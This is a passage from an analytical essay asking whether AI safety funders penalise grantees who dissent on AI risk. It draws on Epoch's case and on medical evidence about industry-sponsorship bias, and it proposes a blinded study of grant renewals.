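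Silence does not always favour the funder's side, either. Epoch was the one institute in the table that depended on safety money while its leader dissented. Apparently not long before Mechanize launched, Sevilla wrote on a forum that Epoch's managers had chosen not to talk publicly about risk or work on measuring it. They disagreed among themselves, thought the evidence fell short of what they were comfortable publishing, and feared alienating "stakeholders skeptical of AI Risk". Other stakeholders, whom Sevilla did not name, had told him they hoped Epoch would first gain influence and then speak out about the risk. He was uncomfortable with that plan and told readers not to expect it.

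### Tide tables and essays

In the same exchange, Sevilla said his impression was that Open Philanthropy funded Epoch mainly to get evidence for its staff's own models of AI progress. Two senior people at Open Philanthropy had praised Epoch's paper on algorithmic progress, which measures how much less computing power a given result needs each year, because it fed directly into those models. He said that Epoch had complete editorial control and that he had turned down topics suggested by the funder's staff. As director, he had an interest in saying so, but he was also volunteering internal matters without clearing them with his colleagues, which makes these claims a little more believable than a press statement.

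A funder with that motive has good reason to ignore the director's opinions, because it can use the work even if the director disagrees with its goals. Withdrawing the grant would mainly have hurt the funder's own forecasts.

This makes the test much weaker. To use invented numbers again, a funder that disliked dissent might still renew the grant of someone who supplied useful data 60 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for a neutral funder. The ratio falls from 4:1 to 4:3, so someone who began undecided would end up 57 percent confident that the funder was neutral, instead of 80 percent. Belrose's interpretability research raises the same difficulty.

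A harder test would involve a writer who produces only opinion. Suppose a foundation pays someone for two years to write essays about AI risk, the essays argue that the risk is small, and the foundation then pays for two more years. The foundation has received only arguments against its own programme, so the renewal would be hard to explain unless it tolerates dissent or wants it. None of the known cases is like this. Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest came closest, but its prizes never came up for renewal.

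If the foundation dropped the essayist, however, we would learn much less. It might have thought the essays were bad, or that they were well written but harmful because they could persuade governments to relax about a real danger. The essayist would see the second reason as punishment for a conclusion, even though the funder would see it as a judgment about usefulness. The definition of conclusion-conditioned grantmaking does not cleanly separate the two when the work consists of conclusions.

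### How medicine measured sponsors' influence

Medical researchers have been testing a similar suspicion about drug companies since the 1990s, with far more data. Companies pay for many of the trials of their own products, and public or academic sources pay for other trials of the same kinds of product, so researchers can compare the two groups.

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) is the standard summary. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, found 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials. The review combined their results as risk ratios, which here means the share of company-sponsored studies with results favouring the product, divided by the same share among the other studies.

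The ratio was 1.27 for results on whether the product worked (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), so if half of the independent studies favoured a product, about 64 percent of the company-sponsored ones would. The ratio for overall conclusions was 1.34. Conclusions also matched results less often in the company-sponsored studies, which suggests that some of the bias arose when people wrote up the trials.

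The reviewers could not detect the slant with standard checks of the studies' methods. Company-sponsored studies and the others were alike in how they assigned patients to treatments, how they followed them up and whether they reported outcomes selectively. The company-sponsored studies were even better at blinding, or keeping people in a trial from knowing who receives which treatment.

The Cochrane reviewers graded the evidence as moderate for results, low for conclusions and very low for side effects. Only four papers reported side effects, and the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93. Nineteen papers gave the size of the drugs' effects, but in ways too different for the reviewers to combine. The review therefore estimates how much more often companies get a favourable answer, but not how much they exaggerate the effects.

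Confounding is a bigger problem. Companies may back better drugs, so their trials should look better. A companion Cochrane review looked at financial conflicts of interest among people who write reviews of medical evidence. It judged eight of its ten studies to be at high risk of bias, mostly because of confounding.

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided much of this problem by collecting trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics in which different sponsors had tested exactly the same combination of drugs. Wyeth, which made Effexor, paid for fourteen comparisons with its rival Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve. Other sponsors ran three such comparisons, and Effexor did better in one. Across her whole sample, a drug looked 49 percent more effective when its maker was involved than when it was tested against the same competitors without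 its maker's money. She also found that companies test better drugs and choose weaker competitors, so simple comparisons of company-funded trials with other trials mix a fair advantage with an unfair one.

Most of the sponsors' advantage disappeared when Oostrom added unpublished trials. The advantage was also smaller after 2005, when medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, which makes it harder to hide one that goes badly.

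The pattern persists in prominent research. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-sponsored trials and found that 92 percent of those with only industry money favoured the sponsor's product, against 80 percent of those with mixed funding. That comparison included no trials without industry money. The most cited trials are also a poor sample, as the famous AI safety cases are, because doctors may cite a trial heavily for bringing good news.

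### What carries over to philanthropy

The figure of 1.27 does not carry over to AI safety grants, because a drug company does much more than fund the research. Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, points out that companies and their contractors design most company-sponsored trials, analyse the data and draft the articles. He estimates that contract research firms receive 70 to 75 percent of what the industry spends on trials. Coefficient Giving, by default, does not ask its grantees for a written report. If Sismondo is right that company control of research causes much of the damage in medicine, a funder that leaves its grantees alone should have a smaller effect.

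It is also hard to find a neutral comparison group. Sismondo can attribute the gap to the companies because he sees no reason to think that other funding pushes medical results in a consistent direction. Critics of safety philanthropy say that charitable funding does, so they would not accept a foundation's grantees as the neutral group. University researchers or government laboratories might serve instead, but people who worry about AI seek out jobs at safety organisations, so the two groups would differ in opinion even before any grant.

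*The impact of investigator bias in nutrition research* describes "white hat bias", in which researchers distort findings on a subject they feel strongly about because they think the cause is righteous. It gives obesity, artificial sweeteners and breastfeeding as examples where this has happened without company funding. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone has a stronger reason than most to overstate a risk estimate. This suggests how safety research might be distorted, but it isn't evidence that safety grantees have distorted theirs.

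Oostrom's finding about unpublished trials is probably the most useful idea to apply here. It suggests looking for reports that grantees decided not to release, as well as for slanted sentences in the ones they released. A critic who read only what Epoch published, for example, would have missed the work its staff dropped for fear of speeding up AI, though nobody has suggested that a funder asked them to drop it.

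Oostrom's main technique, holding the question fixed while the funder varies, is harder to copy. Two drug sponsors can test the same pair of pills on hundreds of patients and compare results, but foundations cannot test the risk of human extinction this way. Two foundations could instead commission separate forecasts of the same measurable things, such as how much computing power AI companies will use in three years, and check whether the forecasters' errors lean towards what each foundation fears.

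### A study of the whole grant list

Public records would allow a better test of retaliation. Researchers could start with every AI safety grant in the funder's database from, say, 2016 to 2023, and keep those that ended long enough ago for a renewal to have appeared. The sample would then include obscure dissenters by the same rule as Hanson. Many grants have no published term, so the researchers would have to apply a fixed rule, such as assuming two years, or ask the grantees.

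Before reading any opinions, they would next decide whose to count for each grant. For general support this might be the organisation's director, and for a named project the lead researcher. One team would collect everything that person had published about AI risk, with dates, and remove names and any mention of money. Two coders would independently rate how likely the writer thought a catastrophe was and whether the writer wanted AI developed faster or slower. People who had published nothing on the subject would form a separate group.

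The coders should not know whose grants were renewed. Someone who knows that a grantee lost funding can easily mistake mild doubt for strong disagreement, or make the opposite mistake if the grantee kept it. Blinding would be imperfect, because many people in this field would recognise Hanson's writing without his name on it. Coders from outside the field would help, though they would need training to distinguish jokes from forecasts.

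A separate team that had not seen the opinions would record whether the funder renewed each grant within about eighteen months of its end, and whether the new grant had grown as fast as the funder's budget. The analysis would count only opinions published before each decision, and would compare dissenters' renewal rates with those of other grantees who did similar work at a similar scale in the same years. Data and laboratory projects would need a separate comparison from essays and advocacy, where any punishment is more likely to show. The researchers should publish these rules before collecting any data, as is standard for drug trials.

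The main obstacle is the small number of cases. The usual statistical standards call for a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm and a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference. By those standards, about ten dissenters and ten comparable grantees would be enough to tell a renewal rate of 20 percent from one of 80, so crude punishment should be detectable. A subtler bias, in which the funder renews 60 percent of dissenters and 80 percent of others, would take about eighty grantees in each group to detect. The table above has one grantee who dissented and later had a known renewal decision. Unless the full list contains many more, the study could show that the funder doesn't routinely punish dissent but could not rule out a moderate bias against it.

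Gaps in the database would make the comparison less precise, and would bias it if they were related to grantees' opinions. The researchers could check by asking a random sample of the grantees who appear to have been dropped whether their funding had really stopped and whether they had applied for more.

Outsiders cannot study the people who were refused funding at the start. Coefficient Giving could make this possible by opening its rejected applications to researchers under a promise of confidentiality. It could also run an experiment in which its investigators assess pairs of proposals that differ only in the applicant's stated view of the risk. The investigators could not be told which proposals were invented, so they would spend some of their scarce time assessing fakes.
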